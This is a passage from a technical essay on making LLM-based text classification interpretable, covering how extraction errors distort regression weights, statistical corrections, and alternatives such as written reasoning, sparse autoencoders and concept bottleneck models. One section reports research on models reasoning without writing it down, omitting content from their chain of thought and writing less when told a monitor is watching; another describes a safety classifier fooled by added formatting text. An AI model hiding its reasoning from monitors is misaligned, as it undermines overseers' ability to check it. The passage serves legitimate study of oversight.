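A small 2024 demonstration by De Santis and colleagues illustrates the problem, although they meant it to show that rules can control a language model. They gave a model the review of the noisy restaurant along with the rule that made it negative. The model predicted "negative" and cited the noise and the rushed service. When they replaced the rule with one under which good food makes a good restaurant, the model predicted "positive" and emphasized the food. Each explanation sounds reasonable and supports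 the conclusion the prompt required. The team shows only two examples of this kind, and the model saw the review as well as the rule.

If the answers are a few hard values, a team could still list the model's prediction for every combination of them. The list would describe the predictions exactly as long as the prompt stays the same and the model always chooses the most probable token, but it would not explain why the model makes them.

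### How extraction errors shrink a weight

Even the weights of a logistic regression describe only how the pipeline uses the measured feature. To learn how the real property relates to the outcome, a reader has to account for the extractor's errors.

Let T be the true answer to the deadline question and M the extractor's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose that a share a of the customers who set no deadline go to the regulator, and a share a + b of those who do. The real slope is then b. Suppose also that the extractor's errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that among emails with the same true answer, the misread ones lead to the regulator as often as the others. Then

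P(regulator | M = 1) = a + b × P(T = 1 | M = 1)

P(regulator | M = 0) = a + b × P(T = 1 | M = 0).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the slope that a regression on the measured feature would find:

measured slope = b × [P(T = 1 | M = 1) − P(T = 1 | M = 0)].

The factor in brackets is 1 for a perfect extractor and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to whether an email contains a deadline. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 emails and an extractor that finds 90% of the real deadlines (90% sensitivity) and answers "no" for 90% of the emails without one (90% specificity).

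| | 30% of emails mention a deadline | 10% of emails mention a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" answers | 270 | 90 |
| Wrong "yes" answers | 70 | 90 |
| P(true yes given measured yes) | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| P(true yes given measured no) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Factor that multiplies the slope | 0.75 | 0.49 |

The extractor is 90% accurate in both columns, but the slope shrinks much more when the property is rare. If 40% of customers with a deadline and 20% of the others go to the regulator, the real difference is 20 percentage points. The measured difference is about 15 points in the first column and just under 10 in the second. Logistic regression weights also shrink, though not by exactly the same factor. In the second column, the weight falls from 0.98 to 0.52.

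This much shrinkage is realistic for a small local model. In Mukherjee and colleagues' hospital-note benchmark, the results for Llama 3.1 8B imply a shrinkage factor of roughly 0.5, if the errors were unrelated to the outcome.

Collecting more texts doesn't reverse the shrinkage. It only makes the estimate of the shrunken slope more precise.

For prediction, however, the shrunken weight is the right one. In the second column, half of the emails that the extractor marks "yes" have no deadline, and 30% of the customers who sent the marked emails go to the regulator. The best prediction for a marked email is therefore 30%, not the 40% that applies to emails with real deadlines. A team that used the true weight instead would make its predictions worse, unless it also improved the extractor.

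Features with more than two values can also have errors that leave the slope unchanged. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) simulated a regression of students' performance on how specific their goals were, scored from 0 to 2. With correct scores, the estimated slope was 0.49. Random errors reduced it to 0.29, while adding 1 to every score changed only the intercept. Such a shift is impossible for a yes/no feature, because an email already scored "yes" can't move up.

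### How correlated features share a weight

Correlated features make weights hard to interpret even without extraction errors. If "mentions a deadline" and "threatens escalation" always had the same value, weights of 1.2 and 0, 0.6 and 0.6, or 3 and −1.8 would all give identical predictions. Someone who saw the last pair might conclude that threatening escalation makes a complaint to the regulator less likely. The training method determines which pair appears, and many methods penalize large squared weights, which favors an even split.

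Extraction errors also move weight from one feature to another. Suppose half of all emails mention a deadline, and 80% of these also threaten escalation, compared with 20% of the rest. Suppose also that a deadline raises the chance of a complaint to the regulator by 20 percentage points and a threat adds nothing. If the extractor detects both features perfectly, a linear regression gives 20 points to the deadline and 0 to the threat. If it detects threats perfectly but deadlines with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the regression gives about 13 points to the deadline and 6 to the threat.

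The threat gets some of the weight because, when the extractor finds no deadline in an email that threatens escalation, it may well have missed one. Ranking features by weight therefore partly ranks them by how well the extractor reads them, and a concrete feature can get weight that should go to a vaguer one that matters more. This may partly explain some of the odd weights that the radiologist found in CHiLL.

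### When errors are related to the outcome

Extraction errors that are related to the outcome can make a weight too large or reverse its sign. Suppose 200 of 1,000 customer emails mention a deadline, and 20% of their senders go to the regulator, compared with 25% of the other 800, perhaps because the company answers emails with deadlines first. The extractor finds all 200 deadlines but also marks 100 furious emails without one, and 60 of their senders go to the regulator. The rate is then 33% for marked emails and 20% for the rest, so mentioning a deadline appears to make going to the regulator more likely.

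The extractor has now marked 300 emails. Of the customers who wrote them, 100 (33%) go to the regulator, compared with 140 (20%) of the other 700. The measured difference is +13 percentage points and the real one is −5, even though the extractor is 90% accurate. The weight still describes the pipeline exactly, because the pipeline does raise its prediction when the extractor answers "yes".

A more accurate annotator can therefore cause more distortion than a less accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *Benchmark Illusion* with a simulated drug study, in which the annotator supplied the outcome (whether a patient's notes mention a harmful reaction) rather than a feature. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two others were about 94% accurate. The one that missed more reactions among treated patients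 led to an estimate of 0.37, and the one that missed more among untreated patients led to an estimate of 1.43.

### Different annotators, different conclusions

The most direct evidence about features comes from Egami and Shin's *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026). They reanalyzed 1,412 online complaints to Chinese authorities, for which experts had recorded whether each complaint accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. They asked whether officials were less likely to report complaints containing such accusations to their superiors. With the experts' values, the feature had a weight of −1.04 in a logistic regression, so an accusation multiplied the odds of a report by about 0.35.

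Egami and Shin then replaced the experts' values with those of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 or Llama 4. The three models had similarly high F1 scores, but the weights ranged from −1.87 to −0.39, which means multiplying the odds by between 0.15 and 0.68. All three weights had the right sign. Random errors tend to pull a weight toward zero, so the −1.87 suggests that at least one model's errors were related to the outcome or to the other variables in the regression.

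In other studies, conclusions changed direction. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) studied interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts described their hopes for their children. Sociologists annotated 789 of the interviews, and their annotations showed that refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions. With ChatGPT's annotations, the estimated difference was negative and not significant. ChatGPT's annotations also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often when their eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' annotations gave no evidence of this.

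Ashwin and colleagues traced the problem to errors that varied with who was speaking. For many of the 19 themes, ChatGPT's mistakes were related to characteristics such as refugee status, sex and education. Small models that they trained on the sociologists' annotations showed this pattern for only one theme and were more accurate. The language models they tested, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, are far weaker than current ones.

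Yang and Wang found large differences between newer models too. They used eight open-weight models to grade essays from a randomized trial of a reading program. The program's estimated effect was 0.44 with human graders' scores, but ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B) with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

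In a second reanalysis, Yang and Wang used the eight models to label whether Russian state television was attributing economic news to Russian officials. The original study, which used crowdworkers' annotations, had found that the channel linked officials with good news more often than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite one. The conclusion therefore depended on the choice of model, since the data and the analysis stayed the same. The reversals don't prove that these two models were wrong, because the crowdworkers' annotations aren't necessarily correct.

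Yang and Wang's simulation, both of their reanalyses and the refugee study used annotations as the outcome, whereas a two-stage pipeline uses them as inputs. The study of Chinese complaints shows that inputs can have the same problem. Yang and Wang used only models that anyone can download, and they set the temperature to zero. A local model can therefore give stable answers and still lead to a conclusion that does not hold with another local model. Yang and Wang recommend repeating an analysis with several strong but different models. For a pipeline, this means running several extractors, retraining the second model on each one's values, and comparing the weights.

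### Correcting the weights with human labels

Comparing extractors shows whether the weights depend on the choice of extractor, but not which weights are right. To determine that, most methods need people to assign feature values to some texts.

In design-based supervised learning, researchers choose texts at random, record each text's chance of selection, and have experts assign the true values. They train a model to predict the experts' values from the language model's answers, the outcome and the other variables, and use this model to predict a value for every text. They then correct the regression for the differences between the predicted and expert values in the random sample.

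To correct an average, the method subtracts the average error found in the experts' sample. Suppose the predicted share of emails with a deadline is 18% in both the whole collection and the experts' sample, but the experts find deadlines in 10% of the sample. The corrected share is 18 − (18 − 10) = 10%. The method applies the same correction to the quantities from which a regression computes its weights. It works for any pattern of errors because a random sample has, on average, the same errors as the whole collection. A team may choose difficult texts more often, as long as it knows each text's chance of selection and adjusts for it.

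Prediction-powered inference follows the same logic. The linear regression procedure in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) corrects for errors in outcomes that a model predicted. It runs one regression on the predicted outcomes and another on the prediction errors in the labeled sample, then subtracts the second set of weights from the first. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to features that a model filled in. In the simplest version, the team runs the regression on the labeled sample twice, once with the human values and once with the model's. If the slopes are 0.21 and 0.11, and the model's values give 0.10 for the whole collection, the corrected slope is 0.10 + (0.21 − 0.11) = 0.20.

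Fang and colleagues list two R packages, dsl and pspa, that can correct both features and outcomes, while the Python package ppi_py can correct only outcomes.

Egami and Shin propose a method that needs no expert labels, but does need at least three imperfect annotators, such as language models from different developers. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of yes and no, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how common the property is, and how often each annotator answers "yes" when the truth is yes and when it is no. The method can therefore estimate every annotator's error rates from these frequencies alone.

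It then converts each answer into a score that is right on average:

score = (answer − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

For an annotator with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a "yes" becomes 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 and a "no" becomes −0.1 / 0.8 = −0.125. Texts that have the property then average 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × (−0.125) = 1, and texts without it average 0. The method combines the scores of several annotators so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates have little effect.

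This requires the annotators' errors to be independent after accounting for the true value, the other variables in the analysis and characteristics of the text such as its length. The assumption is weaker than the one behind LFD's kappa threshold, because it allows some texts to be harder for every model. It still fails if the models misread a text in the same way for reasons those characteristics don't capture. Researchers can't test the assumption from the data with exactly three annotators, but they can partly test it with a fourth.

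The table shows how the methods performed on the Chinese complaints. Egami and Shin repeated the analysis on 500 resampled versions of the data, and the last column gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the weight obtained from the experts' values. A valid method should reach about 95%.

| Source of the feature values | Expert labels | Weight | Intervals containing the experts' weight |
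|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,412 | −1.04 | – |
| One language model (three tried) | 0 | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Design-based supervised learning | 500 | −1.28 | 98% |
| Three language models combined | 0 | −0.84 | 86% |

Both corrections clearly improve on a single model. The shortfall from 95% to 86% suggests that the independence assumption held only approximately. A simple majority vote cannot replace the method. Egami and Shin ran a simulation modeled on political advertisements, with annotations as the outcome. Only 54% of the intervals from a majority vote of 15 annotators contained the true value.

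A pipeline with many features can require a lot of human labeling. Correcting ten weights with a sample of 500 texts would take 5,000 judgments, because experts would have to apply every definition to every text.

Keeping the language model's probabilities can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models for the probability of each category and compared regressions on these probabilities with regressions on only the most probable category. They tested each model on news sentences, online comments and protest reports, again with the annotations as the outcome. Without human labels, probabilities gave more accurate weights in only five of the nine comparisons. After correction with 500 human judgments for the news sentences, 300 labeled comments and 450 labeled protest reports, they did so in all nine. In design-based supervised learning,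 using probabilities reduced the error by 0.6% to 4.1%. This would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% for news sentences and protest reports, but by less for online comments, sometimes close to zero.

Soft values are less of a concern in a corrected regression than in the prediction pipeline, where they can leak extra information. The human labels define the quantity that the regression estimates, so any extra information in the probabilities can only affect the precision of the estimate.

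Correcting the weights with a small sample of human labels adds random error. For all three models on the protest reports, the weights from uncorrected annotations were closer on average to the true ones than the weights from design-based supervised learning. Without human labels, a team can't tell whether its own uncorrected weights are this good. Wang and Li also note that the correction can't remove the human coders' own errors, so it can do little for a vague feature like novelty.

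## Are these pipelines more readable than written reasoning or features taken from inside a model?

A two-stage pipeline takes a lot of work because someone has to write the feature definitions, audit the extractor's answers and perhaps label hundreds of texts to correct the weights. Other methods are also meant to make predictions readable, often with less work. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. A logistic regression can predict from the embeddings of a small local model, and software can then find the words that changed its score. A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's internal activity into many rarely active units, which researchers name and use as features. A Concept Bottleneck Large Language Model (CB-LLM) has a layer of units trained to match names chosen in advance.

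| Method | What a reader sees | Must the prediction pass through it? | One text or all? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage pipeline | Answers to defined questions, and their weights | Yes, if the second model never sees the text | All | Writing and checking definitions; often several model runs per text |
| Written reasoning | An argument in plain language | No | One | A long reply for every text |
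| Regression on embeddings | The words that moved the score | No, software finds them afterward | One | Dozens of labeled examples per class; an extra run for every word tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | Named units, and their weights | Yes, if the classifier uses only those units | All | An autoencoder trained for that model; naming and checking the units |
| CB-LLM | Named concepts, and their weights | Yes | All | Training on a large labeled dataset |

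Only the pipeline gives a reader both a written definition of every input and a guarantee that nothing but those inputs' values affects the prediction. This often makes the prediction less accurate, and the guarantee doesn't cover how the extractor arrived at the values.

### Written reasoning

A language model reading a complaint email might write that the customer mentions a deadline and has contacted the company before, and conclude that the customer will probably complain to the regulator. Most people would find this reasoning easier to read than a table of weights. It can also mention things that nobody thought to include in a feature list.

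The model generates its answer after the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the email is still in the prompt, so the answer can also come straight from the email. Write x for the email, f for a pipeline's feature values, r for the written reasoning and y for the prediction. In a pipeline,

P(y | x, f) = P(y | f),

which means that once the feature values are fixed, the email makes no further difference. With written reasoning, P(y | x, r) can differ from P(y | r), and a reader can't see by how much. Every sentence of the reasoning may be true of the email while the angry tone, which the reasoning never mentions, decided the answer.

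Researchers call written reasoning a "chain of thought" (CoT) and study it mainly as a way to catch models that misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes "influence", or why the model gave its answer, from "process", or which steps it took and which topics it considered. Someone who asks why the system flagged a customer wants to know about influence, which a correct list of steps doesn't necessarily reveal. The paper also warns that monitoring the reasoning can fail even when the model needs to write it to reach its answer.

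There is still a good case for reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of monitoring a promising but possibly fragile opportunity. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little control over what their reasoning contained. OpenAI considered this reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily leave something out of it.

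Evidence from late 2026 is less reassuring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used tests at the UK AI Security Institute to track the properties that make models possible to oversee. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team expected. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported the study's main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way.

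Those figures matter because the best argument for trusting written reasoning is that a hard problem forces a model to do some of its work in writing. Judging a one-page email is probably much easier for a current model than a 40-minute competition problem. The model may not need written reasoning to judge the email, and in that case nothing ensures that the reasoning it writes reflects how it reached its answer.

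Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words, far more than an explanation of one email needs. The institute tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use. In OpenAI's tests, according to 凤凰网科技, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. So the reasoning a reader sees may depend partly on whether the model has been told to expect a reader.

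In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting ordinary text, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The team calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects more evidence of the link with perplexity.

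Most of this research is about agents that might do harm. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often use one AI system to review another's actions and reasoning before it can cause damage. A model that sorts complaint emails presumably has no motive to hide anything, but its explanation can still leave out the decisive factor because the model never had to write it down.

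Training may reduce the problem. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, as measured by mutual information. The method improved monitoring for three models whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor, and in other models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, a high reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning explains the output, since a note containing only "I will predict yes" is highly informative about the output but gives no reason for it.

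### What a pipeline does with unseen reasoning

A pipeline forces the prediction to depend on the named features only if the second model has no access to the text. LICEM does not meet this condition because it computes its weights from the text. Neither does a language model that receives the extracted answers together with the original email.

A team could impose the same condition on written reasoning by passing only the reasoning, without the email, to a second model. That would be a two-stage pipeline with the reasoning as its single feature. But the reasoning would usually include the label as its conclusion, so the second model would just copy it.

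Even a strict pipeline only moves the unseen reasoning into the extractor. When the extractor answers "yes" to "mentions a deadline", its answer may depend partly on a general impression of the customer. A model that can solve a competition problem without written steps can surely form such an impression. If the extractor writes a justification before each answer, the justification may be incomplete for the same reasons as any other written reasoning.

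The extractor's reasoning is still unseen, but it now concerns a smaller question. A person can check whether an email mentions a deadline, however the extractor reached its answer, but has to wait to find out whether the customer will go to the regulator. Small local models may have an advantage, because weaker models should do less unseen reasoning if OpenAI's findings about perplexity extend to them. But they also make more extraction errors, which is probably the bigger concern.

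Written reasoning explains one prediction at a time. A model may call a deadline a warning sign in one email and a formality in the next, so even a thousand explanations would not give a reader a general rule. In a pipeline with fixed weights, a deadline adds 1.2 to the score every time. But written reasoning needs no feature definitions or labeled examples, and one long reply may take less compute than the 105 separate runs that CHiLL needs for an x-ray report.

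### Logistic regression on a local model's embeddings

In *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Hill (2025) make predictions from a language model's internal numbers instead of named features. They put each sentence into a prompt that asks the prediction question, such as whether a tweet is ironic, and run it through a compressed version of Llama 2 7B. They then train a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer, from which it would compute the next token, instead of using the model's answer. The method runs on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card.

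With 100 labeled examples, the method averaged 80% accuracy over 17 tasks, compared with 77% for GPT-4 and 62% for Llama's own answers. GPT-4 answered with a single token, so it did not write out any reasoning.

Because the prompt asks the prediction question, the 4,096 numbers already contain the language model's own answer. For a yes/no task, Buckmann and Hill break down the regression's score, in essence, as

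score = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + correction + contributions from everything else,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the scores that the language model gives to the tokens "yes" and "no". The correction changes how the regression uses those two scores. The last part draws on information in the 4,096 numbers that doesn't affect the choice between "yes" and "no". In a two-stage pipeline, the first part would be a feature that restates the label, and the last part would have no names at all.

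A reader can't learn anything from the individual weights, and some of them may reflect chance. With seven labeled examples of each class, about 2.4 of the 4,096 embedding dimensions are expected to separate the two classes perfectly by luck (4,096 × 2(7!)² / 14!). The method still predicts well because the dimensions are highly correlated, so the regression doesn't have to find the few that matter.

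The explanations therefore refer to words. The software deletes a word, runs the shortened sentence through the model, and records how much the score falls:

importance of a word = score of the full sentence − score without that word.

Buckmann and Hill describe these explanations as stable. They tested this on 30 phrases of financial news, using a simplified regression that compressed the 4,096 numbers to ten. The most important words were fairly similar across regressions trained on different random sets of only 30 examples. Many feature searches are less stable, because two runs may return different lists. But Buckmann and Hill varied only the training examples, using one language model and one dataset, and the important words might well differ with another local model.

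Stable explanations can also be consistently wrong. Buckmann and Hill marked the positive and negative words in the 30 phrases, and the rank correlation between the first researcher's marks and the word importances was only 0.31. Deleting one word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which also affects the model's score. When the software deleted whole grammatical phrases instead, the correlation rose to 0.66, but the importances varied about 30% more between training sets. Buckmann and Hill add that some of the shortened sentences made no sense, so it was hard to say what the right answer was.

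For the complaint email, this method might show that "by Friday" raised the score. But if the customer gives the deadline twice, deleting either mention may barely change the score, so both would look unimportant. The reader also has to guess what the highlighted words have in common, and whether the score rose because of a deadline, an impatient tone or something else. A pipeline names the property, so a person can at least test whether the name is right.

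### Internal units that get their names afterward

A sparse autoencoder is a small network attached to one layer of a language model. It converts the layer's activity h, a list of numbers with no individual meaning, into a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activity from z:

z = g(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The function g sets most entries of z, called units, to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ stays close to h. Nobody specifies what the units should represent. After training, a person or another language model looks at texts that activate a unit strongly and names the unit.

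The name given to a unit inside a model is a hypothesis about what the unit detects. A prompted feature starts from a definition, so we only need to test whether the extractor follows it. Suppose a unit named "mentions a deadline" stays at zero for an email with an obvious deadline. The unit may have missed the deadline, or the name may be wrong because the unit responds to dates in invoices. If a prompted feature defined as "mentions a deadline" were zero for the same email, we would know the value was an error.

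A unit is harder to evaluate when nobody defined its concept beforehand. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on precision, which is how often an active unit corresponds to a clear concept in the sentence. It mostly leaves out recall, because measuring how many cases a unit misses would require true labels for the concept. Its main measure of interpretability is the average similarity between the sentences that activate a unit. High similarity shows that the unit responds to something coherent, but the measure doesn't use the unit's name.

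ClassifSAE trains an autoencoder on the internal activity of a language model that already classifies texts, together with a small classifier that copies the model's decisions from some of the autoencoder's units. To test whether the units capture the information that matters for classification, the researchers replace the activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and count how many predictions stay the same. To test a unit's influence, they switch it off and measure how much the predictions change. They report this effect both over all sentences and over only those that activate the unit, because a unit that rarely activates can have a large effect on those sentences but a tiny effect on average.

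In a comparison of five methods, ClassifSAE produced the most coherent concepts, but they had only the second-strongest influence on predictions. Le Bail and colleagues see a trade-off between coherence and influence. This complicates explanation, because the concepts that are easiest to describe may not be the ones that most affect the prediction.

Other researchers use the units as inputs to a new classifier, which is much closer to a two-stage pipeline. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) ran Reuters articles from 2015 to 2024 through a language model with an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had already trained and labeled. They then used logistic regression on 5,000 of the units to predict the next day's stock returns. A trading strategy based on the predictions had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 5.51, compared with 4.91 for one based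 on the same model's ordinary embeddings.

So using the units did not reduce performance here, but 5,000 of them are far too many to read. With only the five most important units, the ratio fell to 3.34, and with 300 it was 5.21. The names are also hard to apply. Two people would be unlikely to agree on which articles fit "negative sentiments conditions acceptance limitations" or "expressing opinions judgments performance events".

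Chen and colleagues deal with this by sorting the names into 17 groups, such as sentiment, markets and technical analysis, and measuring how much each group contributes. Sentiment contributed the most. Software formed the groups from the names alone, so a unit with a misleading name ends up in the wrong group and its contribution is credited to the wrong concept.

Units about dates and time ranked fourth, although they predicted worst when used alone. The team reads this as a sign that the language model uses timing to distinguish short-term news from long-term news. The second model doesn't support that reading very directly, because a logistic regression only adds its inputs and can't give sentiment more weight when the news is short-term. The time units may help in another way, such as by offsetting an error they share with other units.

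Researchers can test internal units in one way that they can't test prompted features, by turning a unit up while the model works and seeing what changes. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the "financial risk" unit and asked the model to divide $100 between stocks and bonds, it put more into bonds. This result supports the unit's name, but it only shows what the unit does when researchers force it on. The unit may respond to something slightly different when the model reads a news article.

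Units can also reveal patterns that a list of questions written in advance would probably miss. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic in 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize prompts that seek help with biological weapons. One unit with a large weight toward "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, which happened to appear mostly in harmless prompts in the artificial training data. When the team added similar instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier classified almost all of them as harmless. A classifier trained on the raw internal activity made the same mistake, but its unnamed weights were much less useful for finding the problem.

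Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, h − ĥ, the part of the activity that the units fail to rebuild. This classifier was about as accurate as the one trained on the units. They didn't investigate why, but they suggest that traces of the units remain in the residual. Either way, the same information can be present outside the named units. Where the units did worse, adding the residual to the classifier closed the accuracy gap, but it also allowed predictions to bypass the named units.

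The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so it works with local models but not with most hosted ones. A team can reuse a published autoencoder, as Chen and colleagues did, or train one on the 10,000 to 100,000 sentences that ClassifSAE needs. A single run of the language model then gives the values of all units, while a prompted extractor may need a run for each question.

### Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models

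Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, choose concept names first and then train units to match them. ChatGPT lists relevant concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. An embedding model scores how similar each training text is to each concept's name. A language model with an added layer of one unit per concept then learns to reproduce these scores, and a weighted sum of the units gives the prediction. Training favors few nonzero weights in this sum, but the concept lists are long, with 208 to 476 concepts per task.

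Before training, an extra step called Automatic Concept Correction sets a concept's score to zero for every text whose label doesn't match the concept's class. Suppose a positive review says the lobster was overpriced but worth it. "Overpriced" is a negative concept, so its training score becomes 0 even though the review describes the lobster that way. The unit then learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". This resembles the leakage from joint training, since the label shapes the values that are supposed to explain it.

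The correction raised accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points on average, to roughly the level of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Without it, CB-LLMs scored lower than the older approach of labeling concepts with a language model on three of the four datasets, although Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues write that CB-LLMs clearly beat that approach even uncorrected. The CB-LLMs' lead therefore comes mostly from the correction, which uses the class labels.

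One of their demonstrations may show the side effect. They removed the "overpriced" unit from a model of restaurant reviews, and 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) did mention something being overpriced. In the other 564, the unit was strong enough to decide the prediction even though the checking model didn't find the idea in the text. Some of those may be the checker's mistakes, but the same pattern would appear if the unit also reflected general negativity.

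The team also asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a concept's name matched the texts that activated its unit most strongly. Three workers answered each question. The comparison system used Llama 3 8B to label the concepts in 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | CB-LLM | Concepts labeled by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST2) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp reviews | 4.33 | 2.67 |
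| News topics | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 4.13 | 2.13 |
| Mean | 4.12 | 2.75 |

CB-LLMs got higher ratings on three datasets and tied on the fourth. Workers saw only the strongest matches, though, so the study doesn't show whether the units fail to respond to texts that fit their names or respond weakly to texts that don't. The human check of LFD's features is much stricter, because people applied the definitions themselves. The baseline was also a small model with limited data, so the result doesn't show that CB-LLMs beat a carefully built pipeline.

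In a second task, workers compared the two systems' explanations of a prediction and more often preferred those from the CB-LLM. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues call this a test of "contribution faithfulness", but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it measures plausibility, because the workers could not know what had produced either prediction.

When the team adapted the design to generate text, the named concepts did not contain enough information to choose the next word, so they added unnamed units alongside. The model could then generate text mainly from the unnamed units, making little use of the concepts. To prevent this, they trained the unnamed units so that a simple classifier could not recognize the concepts from them. Turning on a concept then produced text of the intended kind 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without that training.

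The strongest argument for CB-LLMs is speed. Scoring the concepts for a dataset of 560,000 texts took about 1.6 hours, while Llama 3 8B needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts. Asking a language model about each of 476 concepts in 560,000 texts would take more than 266 million calls. A team with that many texts could still have people apply the concept names to a random sample, which would show how closely the trained units still match those names.

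## Do the features help people predict, check or correct the system?

People can approve of an explanation without getting any use from it. For example, the clinicians who rated BC-LLM's questions as relevant did not use them to make decisions about patients. Someone might use a pipeline's features to predict what the system will do with a new text, to check whether it read a text correctly, or to correct the system. Features that help with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

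### Predicting what the system will do

A system is simulatable if a person who has seen its explanations can predict its output. The usual score is the share of new cases in which the person's guess matches the output, whether or not the output is correct. Only the improvement over people who guessed without the explanations can be attributed to them.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The first two experiments varied whether people saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether they saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, or only its prediction. For ordinary apartments, every version gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behavior came from how the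 team presented the model.

People were best at guessing the model's predictions when they saw two features and their weights, and worst when they saw eight features and their weights, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them. Although people with the clear two-feature model could better foresee its predictions, they followed them no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model did, even though copying the model would have reduced their average error.

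These participants saw the correct feature values on screen, whereas someone who sees only an email has to guess them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a similar task with photographs. They asked 125 people to mark which concepts on a list, such as a bed or a sink, were present in an image. For each of four kinds of scene, software added up the weights of the marked concepts, and the scene with the highest total counted as the person's prediction of the model's output. A comparison group saw ten example images for each kind of scene and no concepts.

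| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the image that people recognized | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model outputs predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

The team used only images for which the annotated concepts lead to the model's output. Anyone who marked every concept as the annotators had would have scored 100%, so all the errors came from judging which concepts were in the images, not from the arithmetic. The eight-concept group's lead over the example-image group could easily be chance, since each group had only about 30 people.

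Most participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. But recognition dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts, so 32 looks more like the most people will tolerate than a number they can use well. Pipelines with five or ten features are well below 32, while CHiLL uses 105 questions.

No study appears to have tested whether people can predict the output of a pipeline that uses prompted text features. The 232 people who rated LFD's and TBM's features applied or judged the feature definitions, but were not asked to predict the system's output.

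### Language models in place of people

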